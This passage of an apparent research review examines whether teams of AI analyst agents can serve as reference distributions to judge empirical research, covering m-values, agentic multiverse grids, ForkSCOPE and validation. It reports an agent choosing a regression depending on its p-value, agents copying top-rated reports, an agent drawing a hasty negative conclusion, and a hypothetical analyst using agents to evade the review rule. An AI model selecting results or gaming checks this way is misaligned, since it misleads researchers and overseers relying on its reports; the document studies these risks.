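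To measure the selection, they reran the agent on 1,000 smaller datasets, each with 16 of the 46 countries. In 500 of these, the chosen regression had a p-value of 0.0123 or less, and in the other 500 it had a higher one. The agent chose the same regression again in 79 of the 500 favourable datasets but in only 32 of the others. If immigration had no effect, p-values of 0.0123 or less would occur in only 1.23 per cent of datasets, so the agent's overall rate of choosing the regression would be

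0.0123 × 79/500 + 0.9877 × 32/500 = 0.065

The rate on favourable datasets, 0.158, is 2.42 times as high. Multiplying the original p-value by 2.42 corrects it to about 0.030. The result remains significant, but the agent's choice clearly depended on what it found.

The m-value gave no sign of this. Gunsilius and colleagues ran 60 agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral requests and collected 811 analyses from their logs. About 12 per cent had a Z statistic as low as the reported one, which gave an m-value of 0.23, or 0.25 with all runs weighted equally. The reported analysis was a popular choice, picked in reruns on the full data by 13 of 20 agents with the pro-immigration request and 11 of 20 with the anti-immigration request. When many analysts look for a clear result and find the same one, that result looks ordinary even though it was selected.

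### Unusual compared with what

An m-value depends on who contributes to the reference distribution, even when the data and the reported result stay the same. In the tutoring example, 6 of 200 specifications gave an effect of at least 9 points. Suppose the organisers add 100 specifications from analysts who doubt that tutoring works, none of which reaches 9 points. The share falls to 6 of 300, and the m-value falls from 0.06 to 0.04. If they instead add 100 from enthusiasts, 12 of which reach 9 points, the m-value rises to 0.12. Gunsilius and colleagues make the same objection, and Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value has meaning only together with the protocol that produced it.

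The protocol may also give different results as models change. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with the original model, Sonnet 4.6, and found that 22 of 37 accepted reports were significant in the direction of the assigned belief, but none were with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. They had first rebuilt the data because Miao and colleagues' file assigned some respondents to the wrong country, but Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly with either file. Opposing personas may therefore no longer lead new models into the parts of the multiverse the personas were meant to cover, and a distribution from 2026's older models could differ from one made a few months later.

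Even a well-chosen distribution would show only how unusual a result is. Suppose an income of 999,996 means "no answer," but 98 of 100 analysts treat it as a real income. The two who notice the code get a very different estimate and an m-value of at most 0.04. A reviewer who saw only the m-values would question those two analysts, even though they are right.

This could easily happen with a synthetic team. In the futures experiment, GPT-5.2's estimates of clients' share of trading were nearly identical. If they had been used as the reference distribution, more than three-quarters of the human estimates would have had an m-value below 0.20, even though many of them support much the same conclusion.

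## Listing the alternative analyses instead of sampling analysts

A reference distribution built from agents' runs contains the analyses the agents happen to choose, weighted by how often they choose them. Researchers can instead have agents list the forks in an analysis, decide which options at each fork are sound, and run the combinations. Gao and Xiao call this approach agentic multiverse analysis. They turned to it after their 150-agent experiment, in which much of the extra computation only rediscovered the same forks.

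### From a published paper to a grid

The method starts from a paper's replication package, its public data and code. One agent drafts a file that records the paper's main claim, and a person checks it. A second agent then recomputes the published estimate. If the result is more than 15 per cent off, the process stops.

A brainstorming agent lists the plausible options for every decision in the analysis, including options that seem wrong, and ties each one to a specific variable or file. For the ten papers that Gao and Xiao assessed, it listed 138 to 266 options per paper, across 10 to 28 decisions. A validation agent then grades every option. A valid option must measure the quantity that the paper's claim is about, suit the study's design and not be algebraically equivalent to another option. The validation agent also decides how to test for statistical significance. The published estimate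 is known by then, but no agent has run any of the alternatives, so the grades cannot depend on their results.

The ten lists contained 1,857 options. The validation agent rated 952 of them valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Running every combination would be impossible, so the agent picks the four to eight forks it considers most consequential, crosses their valid options and fixes the remaining forks at a default. It also adds a few questionable options as extra specifications. A typical grid has between 100 and 250 specifications in total.

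An implementation agent writes and runs the code for the grid, and a review agent checks the code and recalculates three specifications chosen at random. Across the ten papers, the review agents found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. For example, the real effect contaminated one agent's placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. The implementation agents had to correct or rebut every finding before anyone used the results.

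The brainstorming, validation and review agents all ran on Claude Opus 5, and the agents that wrote the code ran on Claude Fable 5. Separate sessions keep an agent from approving its own work, but if Opus 5 fails to generate an option during brainstorming, the validation agent cannot grade it and the review agent, which uses the same model, is likely to overlook it too. An assessment took two to five hours of agent time and cost between $28 and $96.

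### Ten published conclusions

All ten papers came from the archive of one management journal. Gao and Xiao picked three while building the system, drew five at random and chose two for their topics, so the results do not estimate how robust the journal's papers are in general. Gao and Xiao do not name the papers.

The table shows the percentage of specifications that gave an effect in the published direction and the percentage that were also statistically significant, which Gao and Xiao call the survival rate. The last column gives the survival rate when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole assessment with its own list of forks. It is blank where the two assessments are not comparable.

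| Paper | Specifications | Published sign (%) | Survival (%) | Survival with GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 243 | 72 | 9 | 30 |
| C | 176 | 95 | 3 | 6 |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99 | 78 | 0 |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40 | 7 | |
| E | 108 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100 | 67 | |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68 | 20 | |
| G | 110 | 95 | 17 | 6 |
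| H | 180 | 77 | 0 | 38 |
| I | 168 | 64 | 10 | 46 |
| J | 192 | 93 | 47 | 0 |

These percentages imply that about 79 per cent of the 1,755 estimates kept the published sign and about 22 per cent were also significant.

Gao and Xiao write that survival ranges "from unanimous to zero", but the highest survival rate in their results is 78 per cent. Only the sign was unanimous, and only in Paper A and the main analysis of Paper F. Paper F comes closest to unanimous survival, because its main result was significant in every specification that used its authors' preferred functional form.

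A low survival rate need not mean that the alternative analyses disagreed with one another. Paper C studied a treatment that applied to whole areas, but calculated the uncertainty as if smaller units within each area were independent. Suppose a policy starts in ten cities with 100 shops each. Other events in a city can affect all its shops, so the data contain much less information than 1,000 separate tests would. When the agents allowed for this, the p-value of Paper C's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. The median estimate in the grid was still about 1.2 times the published one. Most of the fall in survival to 3 per cent therefore came from one decision about how to calculate uncertainty, which applied to the entire grid.

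In Paper E, by contrast, the direction of the estimated effect changed. Units adopted a policy at different times, and the published analysis used early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. That comparison can reverse the sign of the estimate. If a late adopter gains 2 points while an early adopter, still benefiting from the policy, gains 3, the policy appears to have lowered the late adopter's outcome by 1 point. Without such comparisons, 84 of the 108 estimates had the opposite sign to the published one, though only one of these was significant.

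High survival can also be misleading. Paper J's conclusion survived in 91 specifications, but 90 of them also showed an effect before the treatment, so something other than the treatment probably explains the result.

### One agent's rulings and the whole grid

GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same overall verdict as Opus 5 on six of the ten papers. On Papers A, D and H, the two models disagreed about the significance test rather than the estimates. For the first outcome of Paper D, Opus 5 chose a test that left 78 per cent of the specifications significant. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the study had too few treated and untreated units for any test to be informative, so it counted none of them as significant. For Paper H, the share of significant specifications was zero with Opus 5 and 38 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

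The disagreement on Paper I began with the lists of analytical choices. Opus 5 found that the treated and comparison groups were already on different trends, and required every specification to adjust for this. GPT-5.6 Sol never listed that adjustment, and its survival rate was 46 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for Opus 5. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend combining lists from several models.

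A combined list would not settle which significance test to use. When Gao and Xiao asked a third model, GPT-6 Astra, to judge the options for Papers A, D and H, it did not approve any test for A and D, and it agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on H. A synthetic team would show this kind of disagreement as spread among its analysts. In a grid, one agent chooses the test for every specification, so readers see the disagreement only if someone repeats the assessment with another model. Organisers could reduce the problem by reporting survival separately for each defensible test.

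Some of the evidence from the assessments depends less on such rulings. In five of the ten papers, the paper's own data contradicted an explicit statement about an analytical choice. One paper said that calculating uncertainty at the level of assignment did not change the results, but doing so made every main specification lose statistical significance. When a paper explained a choice in detail, the agents often found that the data supported the choice.

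### Finding forks in finished analyses

ForkSCOPE, which Balaji and colleagues published in September 2026, works in the opposite order. Agents first analyse the data as they like, and language models then reconstruct the forks from the finished code and reports.

A model reads each script and marks every line as part of a decision or as routine code, then links the decisions to sentences in the report. It merges two decisions into one option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. It then puts two options in the same fork if a competent analyst could not use both in the same script. For example, dropping players without a skin-tone rating and filling in their missing ratings are alternatives, so they belong to the same fork. Adjusting for a player's position belongs to a different fork, because an analyst can do that and also drop the unrated players. People resolve the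 cases that the models cannot.

Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 analyses of the red-card data that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, and to scripts from 19 of the original human teams. Grouping the 3,946 decisions in these 223 analyses gave 777 options at 317 forks. Most of the forks appeared in only a few analyses. The number of forks is imprecise, because repeating the grouping on identical input gave from 281 to 317. The common forks were much more stable, and two independent builds agreed on all 40 forks that appeared in more than ten analyses.

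To find the forks where analysts really differed, Balaji and colleagues calculated the effective number of options,

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … )

where each *p* is the share of analyses that took an option. Two options with equal shares give 2, while a split of 90 to 10 gives 1.22. Seventeen forks had a value above 1.5 and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses. The formula counts "never reached this fork" as an option, however. If half the analyses reach a fork and all of them choose the same option, the result is still 2. Some of the 17 may therefore be steps that many analysts skipped, with little disagreement among those who took them.

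### What a fixed list misses

Bertran and colleagues had already sorted the same agents' decisions into 21 fixed categories, and a third of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of them. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91 per cent of the eleven main decision points in their codebook. But 60 per cent of the decision points that the analyses used most often had no counterpart in that codebook, which supports Balaji and colleagues' warning about fixed lists.

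A decision's frequency does not show how much it matters. One of the missing decisions was to switch off all software warnings, which changes no estimate by itself. Another was to search through specifications outside the submitted code, which can make a reported p-value meaningless. The decision most strongly associated with the agents' verdicts was how to calculate standard errors, which the existing codebook already covered.

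On analyses held out from the fitting, 36 forks together explained 29 per cent of the variation in verdicts but only 8 per cent of the variation in the log odds ratio. These are also correlations, because the agents chose their own options. The study shows that fixed lists leave out many common decisions, but there is less evidence that the omissions change the results. Balaji and colleagues cite one case, from Bertran and colleagues, in which a decision outside the list changed the conclusion.

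A list based on written reports would miss even more. From the text alone, ForkSCOPE could recover about 64 per cent of the decisions in the agents' code and 53 per cent of those in the human teams' code. Between 7 and 9 per cent of decisions were in the code but not mentioned in the report, though that figure roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. It should help that the brainstorming agent in Gao and Xiao's system reads the code and data as well as the paper's design.

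Even if every alternative were listed, a grid would not cover every combination of them. Analyzing the red-card data involves 17 contested choices, and with only two options for each, there would be 131,072 combinations. A grid of a few hundred specifications has to hold most of these choices fixed, so its results leave out the variation they would have caused.

### Runs that follow a written method

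Some of the spread in a synthetic team's results comes from instructions that leave many choices open. Bertran and colleagues tested how much spread remains when the instructions are more specific. They gave their AI analysts the documented method of Pope and Pope, one of the human teams in the red-card study, and let the analysts depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the human team's result. The analysts still had to make decisions that the team had not documented, but these did not change the conclusion.

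This result comes from one method applied to one famous dataset, and Bertran and colleagues show the clustering in a chart without reporting a measure of the spread. The agents may also have known the published findings, which would have helped them notice and correct an estimate that looked wrong.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, April 2026) was a much larger test, with less uniform results. Agents were used to rebuild the results of 48 economics and political science papers. Human checkers had already confirmed that the original code reproduced each paper's results. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agents received the description, the empty tables and the data, but not the paper or its code, and wrote new code to fill in the tables.

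Between 78 and 91 per cent of the agents' regression coefficients had the same sign as the original, depending on the model and the software that ran it. For the three best agents, the share was above 85 per cent. An agent that always guessed "positive" would have matched the sign of 68 per cent. More than 70 per cent of the three best agents' coefficients fell within the original 95 per cent confidence interval, and the best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source program OpenCode, exceeded 80 per cent.

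These figures leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce. The best agent produced 81 per cent of the coefficients, so if the missing ones counted as failures, its figure would fall from 91 per cent to about 74 per cent.

Repeated runs also differed. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. The average accuracy of most tables hardly changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between two runs of the same agent, judged by the original standard errors. Agents that follow a written method therefore get most results in the same direction, but their estimates can still differ.

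### Missing facts and real choices

Kohler and colleagues traced the larger discrepancies most often to incomplete or incorrect descriptions in the papers, and less often to mistakes by the agents. They used GPT-5.4 to do the tracing, and several of the agents ran on the same model, so the results may overstate how often the papers were at fault. But some omissions are clear. For example, one paper did not mention that the code 200 stood for the Democratic Party in its dataset. Claude Code assumed the code was 100 and got worse results than the OpenCode agent, which assumed 200.

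Researchers can reasonably measure trading volume in either dollars or shares, but only one party code is correct. If half the runs in a synthetic team guessed the wrong code, the team's results would vary, but the variation would not reflect reasonable disagreement among researchers. Better documentation of the data would fix this problem and still leave open legitimate choices, such as the one between dollars and shares.

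Neither experiment measures how much of a synthetic team's spread comes from vague instructions, because neither compares the spread with and without a written method. Researchers could measure this by giving the same agents only the question at first, then the estimand, and finally the full method, much as Huntington-Klein and Portner did with human teams.

### Agents' weights and equal weights

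Sampling analysts weights each specification by how often agents choose it, while a grid counts each one once. The two methods can therefore give very different summaries of the same set of analyses.

Suppose pupils choose whether to have tutoring, and researchers want to know how many points it adds to their scores. The researchers must decide whether to adjust for last year's grades and whether to use the final exam or the average of all tests. The table shows the four specifications these two forks produce and how often 100 invented agents choose each.

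| Specification | Estimated effect | Agents choosing it | Weight in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted, final exam | 1 | 72 | 25% |
| Adjusted, all tests | 2 | 18 | 25% |
| Unadjusted, final exam | 7 | 8 | 25% |
| Unadjusted, all tests | 8 | 2 | 25% |

The average effect is 1.8 points among the agents and 4.5 points in the grid, and the medians are 1 and 4.5 points. A reported effect of 8 points would look extreme beside the agents' results, with an m-value of 0.04, but its m-value in the grid would be 0.50.

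The agents' weights are better than a grid's here if most agents adjust for earlier grades on the grounds that keen pupils are more likely to sign up. But agents can also agree out of habit. That may be why nearly all the Codex agents measured trading volume in shares, whereas a grid would have given dollars half the weight.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because an approach counts for more when the list includes more versions of it. Suppose the brainstorming agent adds a second way to adjust, using average grades from the past two years, and it gives the same effects as the first, 1 and 2 points. The grid now has six specifications, four of them adjusted, and its average falls from 4.5 to 3.5 even though the new results only repeat earlier ones. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their survival rate counts each specification once, however closely it resembles the others.

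Their Paper A shows how much the weighting of specifications can matter. The conclusion survived in 58 per cent of the distinct specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2 per cent of those that used an alternative. The overall rate was 30 per cent because the specifications were split roughly equally between the two definitions. If 90 per cent of analysts preferred the published definition, weighting by their preferences would raise the rate to about 52 per cent.

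Once a grid exists, organisers can apply several sets of weights without running new analyses. For Paper A, the effect is positive under every set, because every specification gave a positive estimate. Whether most analyses find it significant depends on how much weight the published outcome definition deserves, which organisers cannot determine by counting specifications.

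## Could a synthetic team help to supervise research judgment?

A supervisor without an answer key could use a reference distribution to decide which results need an explanation. Miao and colleagues propose that reviewers build one with AI analysts for studies that leave many choices open. The report under review could come from a person or another AI system.

The supervisor would first fix the models, the prompts and the rules for excluding faulty runs, preferably before seeing the report. If the reported result was in the tail of the reference distribution, the supervisor would ask which choice caused the difference and why the analyst made it. An analyst who had noticed that an income of 999,996 meant "no answer", for example, could say so and keep the result. Gao and Xiao suggest a similar exchange for journals, in which authors either explain why an alternative analysis does not suit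 their data or accept that their conclusion depends on one choice.

### What researchers have tried

The most developed use of a synthetic team is to decide which work a person should check. Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 human specifications on immigration and welfare, and 13.5 per cent fell below 0.05. But they did this years after the human teams had finished, and they do not report whether these unusual specifications contained more errors than the others. It is therefore unclear whether checking them first would have been a good use of a reviewer's time. When Gunsilius and colleagues tested the m-value on a result that an agent had demonstrably selected, it was 0.23, too high to prompt a review.

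A second use is feedback, where the analyst learns how its result compares with the others and can revise or defend it. None of the experiments with synthetic teams has tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from Gao and Xiao's 150 agents. They changed their methods after written reviews without coming closer together, and then largely copied the top-rated reports. An analyst that sees what most others found might copy them too.

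Training a model on such distributions is only a proposal. Miao and colleagues point out that scientific AI systems learn mainly from published papers, which usually contain the analysis their authors chose. Reanalyses by agents could add sound alternatives that nobody reported. Miao and colleagues would also extend the method to other choices that affect a conclusion, such as the benchmark used to compare AI models or the software used in bioinformatics.

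### What it costs

| Exercise | Scale | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| #fincap | 164 human teams, 343 researchers | About 27 person-years |
| Gao and Xiao's experiment on a US stock fund | 150 agents, three stages | $1,558 |
| Agentic Bootstrap on immigration and welfare | 60 agent runs | About $100 |

The #fincap figure averages about two months of work per team, while each agent in Gao and Xiao's experiment cost about $10 for all three stages. At $100,000 per person-year, the labour in #fincap was worth $2.7 million, more than 1,700 times the total cost of the agents.

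The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different data and the agents' costs exclude the time researchers spent preparing data, writing prompts and checking results. The $100 is 60 runs at $1.68 each, so it apparently also excludes the AI review of some 6,000 specifications. Even at ten times the price, a synthetic team would be affordable for many projects that could never recruit 164 human teams. One reference distribution can also be used for every report on the same question and data.

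Human checking could cost more than running the AI analysts. If a rule picks out 200 of 1,000 reports and a specialist needs three hours to check each one, that is 600 hours of work. The value of the proposal therefore depends on how many of those 200 reports have problems.

### A test on the futures data

The experiment with 164 human teams and 158 runs of GPT-5.2 can show which human results such a rule would flag. Huang and colleagues did not test such a rule or make the calculation below, which uses the percentiles they published for the reported estimates.

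Suppose the supervisor questions any result below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the AI runs, that is, any result with an m-value below 0.20. If human and AI results followed the same distribution, the supervisor would question about 20 per cent of the human teams' results. The published percentiles put limits on the actual share but do not give it exactly. All estimates are in per cent per year.

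| Hypothesis | AI 10th to 90th percentile | Human 10th to 90th percentile | Human teams questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Market efficiency | −4.1 to 3.4 | −23.7 to 3.7 | 35–75% |
| H2 Realised spread | −10.4 to 15.3 | −6.9 to 21.5 | 10–35% |
| H3 Client share of volume | −3.7 to −3.7 | −3.8 to −0.1 | At least 85% |
| H4 Client realised spread | −9.3 to 6.8 | −6.7 to 20.4 | 10–35% |
| H5 Client market orders | −0.2 to 120.0 | −1.6 to 1.0 | 25–50% |
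| H6 Client trading revenue | −2.6 to 8.9 | −192.1 to 56.5 | 35–75% |

The rule fails most clearly on H3. At least three-quarters of the human teams lie above the AI runs' 90th percentile, although the human and AI medians differ by only 0.4 percentage points a year. The AI runs agree so closely that almost any other reasonable method looks unusual. A supervisor who followed the rule would have to question at least 139 of the 164 teams, mostly about differences too small to change the conclusion.

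On H1, at least a tenth of the human teams reported estimates below the lowest AI estimate, −6.6 per cent. Questioning these teams could be worthwhile, because some may have averaged relative changes in noisy daily data, which can greatly exaggerate a trend.

On H5, a report that the share of market orders grew by 50 per cent a year would pass, with an m-value between 0.20 and 0.50, even though such growth is far outside the human 10–90 range. The faulty AI runs at the top of the distribution make this implausible result look ordinary. The rule would also flag at least a quarter of the human teams, including those that found a modest decline of 0.6 per cent a year.

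A more lenient rule would not solve the problem. If the supervisor questioned only results outside the full range of AI estimates, the share of human teams questioned on H3 would fall to between 10 and 35 per cent. But one AI run on H1 estimated growth of 213 per cent a year, so the supervisor would no longer question a report of 200 per cent.

Removing the faulty runs would help on H5 but leave too narrow a range of AI estimates. After projection, which removes the likely mistakes, all the AI estimates for H5 lie between −1.1 and −0.1 per cent. A report of 50 per cent would then stand out, but at least 60 per cent of the human teams' reported estimates would also lie outside that range.

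The supervisor could instead decide in advance how large a difference matters. With a tolerance of 1.5 percentage points on either side of the AI median, the supervisor would accept at least 65 per cent of the human teams on H3. Someone who knows the subject has to choose the tolerance, because the importance of a 1.5-point difference may depend on the question.

These percentages are not false-alarm rates, because nobody knows which human results were sound. The human estimates were also made before peer feedback, when they varied most, and the AI runs came from one model that could not see the data. A newer agent with access to the data might do better. But the comparison can still make ordinary human work look suspicious when the AI results vary little, or miss an obvious mistake when they vary widely.

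### Scores, curves and lists of choices

Serafin Grundl, who compared agents with human teams on DACA, concludes in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution that agentic AI systems "will allow us to scale empirical research in economics". The blog suggests that one could read the thinner tails of the agents' estimates as fewer hallucinations. This is an argument for using agents to produce research, but it supports using them as a standard for other people's work only if the human results in the tails were mostly mistakes.

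Huang and colleagues are more cautious. They warn of "precision without alignment", where AI results can agree closely with one another but differ from what human researchers would find. They suggest checking whether AI results fall within the human distribution and, if not, tracing the difference to particular choices in the code. This reverses the roles in the proposal, making human results the standard for AI work. It avoids treating a model's habits as the norm, but only a few questions have a human benchmark, and human practice can be biased too.

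Bertran and colleagues argue that a specification curve should accompany every AI-generated analysis, so that readers see the whole distribution of results. A study's authors could also have AI analysts rerun its documented method. If the results varied widely, the authors could look for choices they had left undocumented, such as how they handled outliers. The AI analysts do not need to represent human researchers for this, but if they share a habit, they could still miss an undocumented choice.

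Gao and Xiao want an editor to give referees a short list of the choices that change a paper's conclusion, without a recommendation to accept or reject it. The paper's authors would see the assessment and could contest it. Gao and Xiao keep humans as judges because deciding whether an alternative analysis is appropriate depends on knowledge of the subject, not because humans catch more mistakes. In their own project, the agents' checks of one another found the substantive errors before people reviewed the same files.

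In the futures test, a list of choices would have been more useful than a score. On H3, it would have shown the supervisor that the AI runs fitted a straight line while most human teams averaged relative changes. The supervisor could then have judged whether that difference explained a gap of 0.4 points, instead of sending the same query to more than 100 teams.

### Errors that the reference shares

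A synthetic team is least able to detect the errors of an analyst that runs on the same model. If the model always treats the code 999,996 as a real income, every run in the reference distribution contains the error, and so does the report under review. The report is a random draw from that distribution, so it has only a 5 per cent chance of an m-value below 0.05, the same chance it would have if the model handled the code correctly.

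Using several models helps only if they tend to choose different methods. Gao and Xiao ran agents on two Claude models, and the agents on both left out the method that #fincap teams used most. That method was biased on noisy daily data, but agents could just as easily omit one that is better than their own. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that models may share blind spots from their training data. They leave open how far the agents' multiverse overlaps with the human one.

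The choice of model can also decide whether a report looks unusual. A report that trading volume in the US stock fund grew by 6.1 per cent a year in dollars would match the median among the Claude agents that counted dollars. About 30 per cent of all the Claude estimates were therefore at least as high, and the report's m-value would be about 0.60. Among the Codex agents, 34 of 35 counted shares traded, and that number fell over the period, so the same report would look extreme.

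Organisers can also shift the distribution of results by changing the mix of personas in the prompts. Miao and colleagues therefore want researchers to fix and publish the whole protocol, but they note that exact replication becomes difficult when companies update their models. A journal that used a new model each year could question a paper one year and accept an identical one the next. Keeping the old model would make decisions consistent but preserve its mistakes.

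### How training could teach conformity

The danger is greatest if a model receives a reward for results near the centre of the distribution. Suppose a model measures trading volume in dollars 60 per cent of the time and in shares 40 per cent of the time. In each round of training, the probability of an option is multiplied by the share of reference runs that chose it, and the two probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If *p* is the probability of choosing dollars, its new value is

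*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

After one round, *p* rises from 0.60 to 0.69. If the retrained model supplies the next reference distribution, *p* reaches 0.84 after the second round and 0.96 after the third. By then the model has almost stopped counting shares, although there is no evidence that dollars are better. Its results now agree even though the question is as ambiguous as before. Gao and Xiao warn of this outcome, arguing that convergence would hide how much a conclusion depends on an option that the models happen to share.

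Miao and colleagues want to expose models to sound analyses that never reached publication, but they do not propose such a reward. This exposure could broaden a model's choices if the training data kept the minority methods. The effect would depend on what the training rewards. A model gains something useful from the distribution if it learns to explain why dollars and shares give opposite trends, but not if it learns only to match the median.

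Feedback to human researchers carries a milder form of the same risk. A junior analyst who expects questions about every unusual result may choose the common method to avoid them, even when another method would suit the data better. The supervisor can reduce this pressure by also asking analysts to justify some results near the centre.

### Judgment that comes before the analysis

A synthetic team starts with a question and a dataset, but much of research judgment lies in choosing them. Researchers also have to decide what evidence would settle the question, notice when an approach has failed, and recognise when they have done enough.

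*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides evidence on the later decisions. The organisers took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The questions came from the papers' original authors, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can choose a worthwhile question. The agents did all the engineering, but these authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

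The agents chose weak evidence and gave up on ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a detector that warns when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on artificial examples, and then argued that no such detector could work. It had 110 hours left but never started again. One of the original authors called it "a huge leap" to draw that general conclusion from a few failed attempts.

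A distribution of estimates from one fixed dataset would reveal little about these decisions. A synthetic team with more freedom might also not help, because the agents could all make the same mistake. When the organisers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it again ran experiments that were too small and ended with a negative result. If 100 such agents formed the reference distribution, a hasty negative result would be near the centre, and an agent that kept going and built a working detector would look unusual.

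The evidence comes from only two projects, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Newer models may also show better judgment. But the limitation applies to any model, because the distribution can only compare answers to the question the organisers ask, and even a typical answer to a trivial question is worth little.

### What a validation would have to measure

Validating a synthetic team would require reports whose quality is already known. Gao and Xiao call for a benchmark of robust findings, null results and cases with planted weaknesses. It should also include correct analyses that differ from the usual approach, since a synthetic team is most likely to question these wrongly. Bad reports alone are not enough. In the experiment with the two AI papers, the AI reviewers rejected nearly every draft, and the organisers could not tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work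 or would have rejected anything.

The main results would be the share of flawed reports that the method flags and the share of sound reports that it flags by mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports have a serious flaw, and the method flags 60 per cent of the flawed reports and 20 per cent of the sound ones. It would flag 60 flawed and 180 sound reports, so only a quarter of the flagged reports would have a serious flaw. Checking 240 reports at random would find about 24 flawed ones, so the method would still find 2.5 times as many for the same number of checks. If it flagged only 5 per cent of the sound reports, more than half of the flagged reports would have a serious flaw.

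A synthetic team would also have to beat simpler methods. An AI verifier that reads the code may find most of the same errors, as Codex 5.6 Sol did in tests with planted errors. Researchers should therefore apply both methods to the same reports and count the flaws that only the reference distribution reveals. The distribution should add the most when every step is defensible but the analyst selected the result, yet the m-value has already missed a known case of this kind.

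To test whether the distribution covers what competent researchers would do, organisers would need new human benchmarks that the models could not have seen in training. They could compare which options the human and AI analysts chose, how often they chose each one, and what estimates they reached. Repeating the exercise with other models, prompts and personas would show how often the same report goes from being classed as ordinary to being classed as unusual.

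The benchmark should include analysts who know the rule and try to evade it. On the immigration question, any Z statistic between −5.3 and 2.9 passed the rule's 0.05 threshold. An analyst who wanted a positive result could have run the same agents for about $100, looked for a specification with a Z statistic just below 2.9, and reported a significant effect without triggering a query.

Finally, researchers would have to test how seeing the distribution affects people and models. They could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without it, then compare how many flaws they find, how long they take and how often they reject a correct but unusual analysis. To test the distribution as feedback, they could have two groups of analysts revise their work on simulated data with a known answer, showing the distribution to only one group. If that group's estimates moved closer to one another but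 no closer to the true value, the analysts would have learned to conform.
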